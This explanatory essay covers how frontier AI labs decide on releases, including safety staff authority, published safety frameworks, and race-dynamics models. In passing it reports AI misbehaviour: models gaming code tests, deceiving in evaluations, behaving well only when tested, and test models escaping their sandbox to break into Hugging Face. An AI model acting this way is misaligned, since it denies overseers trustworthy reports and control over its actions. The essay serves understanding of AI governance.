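# Why an AI lab with AGI would or would not deploy a safe system: incentives, release decisions and the standing of safety staff

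## What has to go right inside a lab before it deploys a safe system?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ in detail. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats AGI as a matter of degree and grades systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching or testing it.

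When a lab finishes a model, someone there has to decide whether to release it to the public, restrict it, delay it, drop it or keep it for the lab's own staff. This choice is the release decision. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, with or without a public release, and it carries its own risks. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts a system as deployed once it leaves development and testing and gains influence over the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. A model that writes its own developer's software could meet that definition even if nobody outside the company uses it.

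Technical alignment research studies how to build a safe system. Even if researchers find a correct method, someone at the lab would have to recognise it as correct, choose it over alternatives that look as good and cost less, and hold the release until the work was done. Otherwise, the lab could ship an unsafe system when it could have built a safe one.

### Soares's conditions

In 2022 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, wrote down what he thought would have to go right for humanity to survive AGI. He put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Some of his conditions concern the wider world, such as enough time before a rival builds the same thing, and some concern the technical problem. The rest concern the organisation that builds AGI:

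- The teams that first gain access to AGI have to care about alignment, and care in the right ways.
- The bureaucracy has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, quite possibly while its experts disagree about the technical facts, and very likely under immense social and time pressure.
- People inside have to notice dangerous warning signs.
- Those people may need a great deal of social capital, the trust and standing that make colleagues act on advice they are free to ignore.
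- The organisation has to hold together and keep its secrets. A split or a leak would hand the technology to others and use up the lead that might have bought time for alignment work.

Soares called this a toy model and argued for the individual items only briefly, but they do depend on one another. Suppose an engineer finds that a model behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested. Her finding changes the release only if a manager can weigh it against a colleague's confident assurance that the last round of training fixed the problem, and is willing to delay the release by weeks. Social capital matters because a manager who cannot judge the evidence may still trust the person who brings it.

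Carlsmith divides the decision to deploy a system into what the decision-makers believe about its safety and what they expect to gain or lose by deploying it. Profit, prestige and fear of a competitor are reasons to release it, while liability, reputation and fear for their own lives are reasons not to. For simplicity, he treats the decision-makers as a single mind. Soares's conditions are largely about the divisions within a lab that this leaves out. In a real company, one group may believe a system is unsafe while another has the power to stop it.

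How much a lab's organisation matters depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Soares granted that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, put less weight on organisation. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said his pessimism came mainly from technical rather than social difficulties. Even in a vastly better social situation, he said, a few coordinated projects could not prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later. His argument is as much about rivals as about technical difficulty, but it implies a limit on what good management at one lab could achieve.

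### Three scenes from a lab under pressure

A year before he wrote the list, Soares argued that a dangerous system might not have to look very good to be deployed, because the people in charge would feel cornered. He was responding to Carlsmith, who had estimated a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 (he raised this to over 10% in May 2022). In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares arrived at 77% for a three-step version of the same argument. He suspected that much of the gap came from Carlsmith's assumption that a dangerous system would have to look at least superficially attractive to deploy.

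He gave three examples. In the first, an AI system draws up plans to kill all humans, and the lab retrains it until it no longer seems to. Alignment researchers warn that this removes only what shallow diagnostic tools can detect, but the lab goes ahead anyway. In the second, the people who worry about misalignment have little social capital. They point out many kinds of flaws, meet scepticism and resistance, and can do little except protest while the team builds a hopelessly misaligned system. In the third, a lab's system is clearly unsafe, but a state already has a copy of the code and is running it recklessly, so the team decides that its own deployment is the smaller risk.

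Carlsmith replied that he expected a much bigger alarm than a decision to retrain if the head of a lab literally saw a system planning to kill everyone. He was less sure about subtler misbehaviour, and he thought the intensity of the race would matter. He found the scene with the copied code easy enough to imagine. He did not respond to the scene of the worried staff, which doesn't mean he agreed with it. That scene requires the fewest assumptions, though, because it could happen at any company where the people who are right lack influence, without a theft or a written plan for murder.

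Leaders would probably act on a blatant sign of danger, but they may never get one. Carlsmith wrote in his report that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would get it caught. He also expected more capable systems to give fewer open warnings, whether or not they were any safer, because they could better predict which behaviour would be corrected.

He also objected to the idea of a "big red deploy button" that a lab presses once, with almost no data on what will follow. Labs try systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and pull them back, and he expected years of useful work of this kind. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a recent version of this argument from the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who finds alignment easier than expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. His argument assumes that no new model will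 bring a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Soares rejects that assumption and expects a system's abilities to jump sharply once its reasoning is good enough. In that case, practice on weaker models would be poor preparation for the model that makes the jump.

Events in 2025 lend the stepwise view some support. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic insider, describes bad signs in models that developers had trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests for its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception. The writer became nervous enough to send an internal memo, but now thinks it aged badly, because Anthropic mitigated most of the Opus 4 deception before release. People noticed the warning signs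 and the lab changed the model before shipping it, much as Soares would want. But the managers in his retraining scene would also see a falling deception rate, which alone cannot show whether the model's aims changed or only its visible behavior.

Carlsmith's last reply was that clumsy institutions can err towards caution. He cited public suspicion of nuclear power and cloning, and the backlash after accidents with self-driving cars. Soares cited the response to COVID-19 and asked why a civilisation that could not ban gain-of-function research, in which a handful of academics make pathogens more dangerous, would restrain an industry with enormous sums at stake. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling. His own examples are also poor evidence of what a company's managers will do before a launch, because the caution in them came largely from the public and regulators.

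### Do the conditions stand or fall together?

If four things must all go right and each independently has an even chance, the chance that all four do is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Soares anticipated the objection that the conditions on his list are not independent, and he agreed that they correlate. He argued that general competence is a common cause of success at all of them, so success at one is evidence of the ability to succeed at the others. However many problems he added, the odds of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He took little comfort from this because he thought that competence was very low and saw no sign of rapid improvement.

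The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities, where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

Suppose half of all labs are competent and meet each condition 90% of the time, while the other half meet each one 10% of the time. Each condition still has a 50% chance of being met overall. But the chance of meeting all four is ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴, or about 33%, more than five times the 6% we would get by treating the conditions as independent. A lab that has met one condition is probably competent, so its chance of meeting the next rises from 50% to 82%.

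Multiplying separate probabilities can also overstate the odds of success. Carlsmith notes that effort spent on alignment competes with effort spent on capability, so careless developers may advance faster. Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of being careful and a 50% chance overall of reaching AGI first, but only a 20% chance of being first if it is careful. The probability that it is both careful and first is then 10%, not the 25% obtained by multiplying the two separate figures. Carlsmith adds that responsible labs may also attract more talent and resources, which would work against this effect. He also doubts Soares's common cause because the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how well institutions respond to it.

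The best-known failure of this kind of reasoning is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which described "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump's campaign and gave him a 2% chance of the Republican nomination (New America, *Democracy's Revenge*). Six stages at 50% each would give about the same figure, 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver published a long post-mortem (Fortune, 2016). Yudkowsky named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that forecasters don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have gone through, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and give every stage a middling probability, so that a longer list yields a smaller number. Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), arguing that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a sequence of steps by multiplying the rate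 at each step, and that this beats guessing the total. Businesses can measure those rates, but nobody has measured how often AI managers recognise a fake alignment solution.

Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith's main argument, which had six steps. Giving each step even odds pushes the final probability towards 1 in 64, whatever the subject. The criticism applies equally to a list of requirements for survival, and Soares proposed comparing a stepwise account of catastrophe with a stepwise account of survival. Soares's conditions are more useful for finding where a lab might fail than for calculating how likely it is to succeed.

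Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough check of whether a lab that is competent in one area tends to be competent in others. Seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies in six domains, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places in all six. On the index's own number scale, the correlation across the nine companies between grades for risk assessment and governance is about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Between risk assessment and current harms it is about 0.6. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, each received a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment.

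This pattern fits Soares's argument, but the institute's method would produce some of it anyway. One panel graded every domain, so a good impression in one may have raised a lab's grades in others. The grades also rest largely on public policies and disclosures, so a secretive lab will score badly in most domains whatever it does in private. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The low level of the grades, with none in the table above a D+ for existential safety, is better evidence for Soares's argument than the correlation between them.

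The same reviewers found that competitive pressure is a common cause of failures across labs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. All four did this although their overall grades range from C+ to D+. This pressure can make several labs fail together, and a more competent lab would still face it.

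### What Yudkowsky asks of those in command

Yudkowsky drew up a stricter standard in November 2017, after a researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, security against theft, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset", and enough resources to stay ahead of less cautious competitors. It describes levels of performance for each, from "token" to "adequate" and sometimes beyond.

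A lab's command structure reaches the token level if it keeps power from people who oppose the idea of aligning AGI. At the adequate level, everyone in the chain of command, including every member of the final governing board, fully understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. Such a board would not object if the technical leaders kept the means to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to publish the AI. Yudkowsky wanted this because he expected that, for at least a year, a lab would have an AGI it could not yet align and could immediately cause a catastrophe by removing the safeguards.

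For the alignment mindset, Yudkowsky argued that an organisation needs a technical lead who has already proved able to invent deep safety measures and who has "effectively unlimited political capital" inside it. The social capital in Soares's list helps a worried employee win an argument, but Yudkowsky wanted the lead to have so much more that they would hardly need to win one. He required this much because he did not trust ordinary managers to judge the argument. He argued that people with ordinary caution may fail to recognise a deeper kind, and that people with no caution cannot tell useful paranoia from executives' empty talk about safety.

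This diagnosis makes his remedy hard to apply. Managers who cannot recognise good judgement about alignment do not know whom to trust with unlimited capital, and if they choose a confident expert with a fake solution, nobody will be able to resist. Yudkowsky wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, with a possible exception for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He regretted the lack of clear instructions that did not depend on particular people, and without them a board cannot write his answer into its rules.

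Yudkowsky wanted the people who hold vetoes to have good values as well as technical understanding. He thought the first AGI that a lab could direct at all would be barely safe to operate and no match for an unconstrained superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to keep everyone else from building one, and any later large-scale use of AGI would need their consent. They could do lasting harm by approving a dangerous system or by forbidding good uses of a safe one. In 2026 it was still not always clear who would hold such a veto. In its recommendations to Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute noted that no identifiable body there could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

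## Who decides on a release, and what formal power do safety staff have?

Safety staff are employees who find, measure and reduce the dangers of a lab's models. They rarely make the final decision on a release. At OpenAI they advise the chief executive, who may overrule them. At Anthropic the chief executive decides together with a designated officer. Both labs set out these arrangements in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Formal authority is the power that such written rules give a person or body.

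### OpenAI, from finished training to launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests on a new frontier model before the company sells access to it. The tests cover three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that could speed up AI development. Staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals could hide what it can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company.

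The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which ran these tests, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but according to both accounts, senior staff in separate subject areas now do the work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If no single team sees all the results, Jain and the advisory group have to combine them.

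The advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. If the automated results are not enough, the group can ask for a deeper study, such as an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

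A model with a High capability needs a second report, which covers its safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group's participation, since the framework expressly denies it the power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so an adviser who objects too often could lose her seat within a year by not being reappointed.

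These rules date from April 2025. They were still in effect in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. In this process, the advisory group may review the model, but its review is not a fixed step.

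The group's legal position is even weaker. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements, while calling the older document the foundation of its approach. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Not For Private Gain object that the new framework omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If they are right, OpenAI could ignore the advisory group without violating the new framework.

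### The board committee that can halt a release

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which is a for-profit company. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has much more formal authority than the advisory group. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement also provides for a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

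The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said it had met no pushback. Outsiders do not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. Not For Private Gain points out that every member of the nonprofit board except Kolter also sits on the board of the for-profit company. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026 but had not named one by September. The committee's members work part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that they have their own staff. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to TechYes' account of Kolter's testimony, but they work for the company that the committee oversees. OpenAI has not published the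 contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which ones need the committee's approval.

Some of the most important decisions also come well before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. A right to halt releases is little help if harm occurs during testing and the committee learns of it afterwards.

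### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. Version 3.4 (2026) centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. Staff experts assess the dangers and draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead.

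On paper, this officer has more power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group, because the chief executive cannot complete the procedure alone. But the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. It also doesn't protect the officer from dismissal, so a chief executive determined to launch might find it easier to replace the officer than to persuade them.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the two officials have made it. The Trust's members have no financial stake and elect some of the directors. The board and the Trust receive the employees' criticisms along with the report, so an objection can reach people above the chief executive even if he rejects it. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that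 other companies' models already pose.

The Trust has gained some influence since February. It can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers it chooses. The review may still come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to comment within 30 days. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff could be working with the model throughout that time.

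Employees at both labs can report breaches of the rules. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and lets employees report to someone who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Neither lab provides a formal appeal for an employee who thinks her colleagues followed the rules but misjudged the evidence.

### Google DeepMind and the other labs

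Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the company's response when a model approached a dangerous capability. Such a council can act as a check if its members are willing to disagree with management, but it is not an independent veto, which the Future of Life Institute found the company lacked.

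Microsoft's framework from the same month left the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI no credit for having a dedicated executive risk officer. They gave Microsoft a little credit for mentioning a related role, which it did not describe in detail.

| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | Who hears an appeal |
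|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit board | The board may reverse a decision; staff can report breaches but have no formal appeal |
| Anthropic | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report and colleagues who criticise it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, in effect; also the board and the Trust if the case depends heavily on marginal risk | No formal appeal; the board and the Trust see internal criticism, and staff can report breaches |
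| Google DeepMind | Internal councils (2025 rules) | Executives, with council approval of the response plan (2025 rules) | No identifiable body independent of the executives | Nobody who could halt a launch without the executives |

### When a lab may relax its own rules

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. It must first confirm rigorously that such a model has been released and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

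The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but that limit depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten. If OpenAI is at 9 and a rival releases a comparable model at 5, OpenAI may drop to 6. If another rival then releases one at 3, OpenAI may drop to 4. Each change could pass the test of overall risk, because the rival's release would already have created most of the risk. The people who apply that test work for the company that wants to launch the model.

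Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to adopt the recommended measures if its competitors don't. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the change as a rollback of Anthropic's commitment to pause.

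Anthropic argued that a careful lab's pause could make the world less safe. If other developers carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The promises to delay that remain apply to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that bring about a doubling in the pace of AI progress. There are two cases:

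- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

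Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to one. In Soares's similar scene with the copied code, a team deploys an unsafe system because someone more reckless is already running it. Anthropic's policy would not forbid that choice, but it would require the board and the Trust to approve the reasoning, because the argument for deploying would depend on marginal risk.

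The change has some merit, because a promise that a lab would break under pressure gives outsiders false comfort. The new reports also require Anthropic to admit when its models pose significant risks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company can now signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. But the change replaces a commitment to stop with a commitment to explain, and it weakens the position of safety staff. Before February, an employee who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a written rule. In a close race, she now also has to win an argument about what competitors are likely to do, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

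### How the frameworks score

Two labs are too few to show what rules are normal in the industry. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Their 65 weighted criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

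The researchers also calculated a score for an imaginary company that copied all of its peers' best practices, using the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance, 54% for treatment, 47% for identification and 39% for analysis. The overall score matches the average of the four, after rounding, which fits a weight of one quarter for each area.

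Governance had the widest gap, with the median company scoring only 20%. The area covers decision-making, people whose job is to challenge decisions, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a position in detail. The low governance scores are harder to excuse than the low scores for risk analysis, where some methods do not exist yet, because a company can already appoint an auditor or write down who can veto a launch.

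Many commitments are also too vague to give safety staff much leverage. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause in development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. A stated limit would strengthen a safety officer's case for delaying a launch, because she could show that the risk exceeds it rather than argue about what is appropriate.

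The study measures what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and its scores are partly subjective. It also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% does not apply to the current policy. The new version gives the Trust more say over outside review but drops the unconditional commitment, so it is hard to guess how the total would change.

### Two tests of written power

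OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release. Such a board can only object to models submitted to it. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 before the board had approved it.

OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab.

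KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Murati's testimony does not establish that the model skipped the review. But if her account is right, bypassing the review required little more than one executive assuring another that the lawyers had agreed to an exception.

OpenAI's current framework partly closes this gap. The Safety Advisory Group, rather than the executive who wants to launch a model, decides whether the model needs review when that is unclear. The chief executive can still make the release decision without the group.

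The second test involved much greater formal authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

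Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he had at times deceived her and had set executives against one another. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The board had also struggled to get information. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board had voiced extreme concern that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board.

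The directors had the authority to remove Altman without a full public explanation, but they could not make employees accept the decision on trust. The dismissal was not a decision about a model, so it does not directly show what would happen to a safety veto. But a veto would also depend on employees accepting it. If most of them would rather leave, and another company is ready to hire them, the board can enforce its decision only by losing much of the company.

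Kolter's committee has asked for much less. A delay leaves the chief executive in his job and the employees' shares intact, which may be why the committee has met no pushback. There is no public record of the committee refusing a release outright or holding back a model for months while a competitor launched one.

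## What does a lab gain or lose by waiting?

A committee that asks for a delay is asking the company to pay now to avoid a disaster that may never come. The company gains by agreeing only if

Δp × L > q × f × V + C

Here Δp is the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of disaster, and L is the loss the lab itself would suffer in a disaster. V is the value of the lab's lead over its competitors, q is the chance that the lab loses part of that lead by waiting, and f is the fraction it would lose. C is the direct cost of the delay, such as idle hardware and postponed sales.

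Suppose a lab's lead is worth $100 billion. If the lab waits, it has a 30% chance of losing half of that lead, an expected loss of $15 billion, and the delay itself costs another $2 billion. The extra work lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. Waiting then pays only if the lab itself would lose more than $17 billion ÷ 0.01, or $1.7 trillion, in a disaster, which is more than all but a few companies have ever been worth.

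The answer depends heavily on Δp. If the extra work cut the risk by ten points, the threshold would fall to $170 billion. Finance staff can estimate most of the other terms, but safety staff have to estimate Δp, and they seldom have data that would show whether it is one point or ten.

A lab may also lose more ground by waiting as AI improves. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that a lab that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a competitor's AI could do all of that competitor's research, thousands of copies working around the clock might get through several months' work in a month, and the gap would keep widening. Labs would then lose the most by waiting just as their systems became most dangerous.

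### Losses that fall on other people

A company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose the lab in the example is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save society an expected $100 billion but save the lab only $10 billion, which is less than the $17 billion cost of waiting. Waiting may also cost society less than it costs the lab, because a competitor gains much of the lead the lab loses, although users have to wait longer for any benefits from the model.

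Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this and the hope of a government bailout among the distortions that lead companies to take too little care. An extreme disaster could also leave no court to award damages. The lab's executives might die in it too, and fear of that should make them somewhat more careful, but this fear is no greater if the disaster kills a billion people than if it kills only them.

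A more valuable lab has more to lose from a disaster. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, investors expected Anthropic's stock market listing to value the company at more than $2 trillion. At that value, cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point would save up to $20 billion, just enough to justify the delay in the example. But this assumes that a disaster would destroy the company and that the lead is still worth only $100 billion, when a high valuation may well reflect a more valuable lead.

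### The race model

The formula takes competitors' behaviour as given, but they face the same choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out how much safety each team would choose if several were racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has these variables:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If that team wins, s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.
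- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race. When it is small, a team can win by taking more risk.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team chooses the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But its safety is also lower by that amount in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when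 e × s/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(n × e), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

If every team knows all the capabilities, only the top two teams matter, separated by a capability gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level more than Δ below it, which would give the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ instead of (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore chooses the highest s at which the runner-up has no reason to do this, which is s = Δ/e, again with a maximum of 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster from these two equations.

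| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

The risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them, and falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, extra teams raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two, and that gap limits how much safety the leader can maintain and still win.

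The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports the surprising finding that teams create more danger the more they know about one another. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. But danger doesn't always increase with information. If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is s = c/(1 + e × (n − 1)), and in the first row of the table the risk would be 56%, higher than with full information. Much of the harm therefore comes from teams learning their own capability.

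The percentages mean little, because they depend on arbitrary units. The model also makes two assumptions that matter for a real lab. The first, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster gives every team a payoff of zero, and so hurts them all equally. The second is that each team chooses only once, so it can't slow down on the condition that its competitors do the same.

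*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops the second assumption. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own rate. If the danger is low enough and the firms value early profits highly enough, they race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, the model has two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both pause to let safety research catch up. Faster safety research favours pausing, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. Two labs could therefore agree completely about the danger and still race because each expects the other to.

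*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, presumably because a lab cannot respond to cheating it cannot see. The same paper identifies three reasons labs race: they value early profits more than later ones, they impose some of the hazard on others, and they compete for the prize. A pact between labs could end the competition, but they would still have little reason to count the harm to everyone outside the pact.

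### The dangerous valley

Better alignment can make the outcome worse if it makes a system safe enough that its developer chooses to release it, while the risk to everyone else is still too high. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley. A purely selfish developer would not release a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would hurt it too. It would release a very safe system, but that would do little harm. With a system between these extremes, the developer gains from release while society bears most of the remaining risk.

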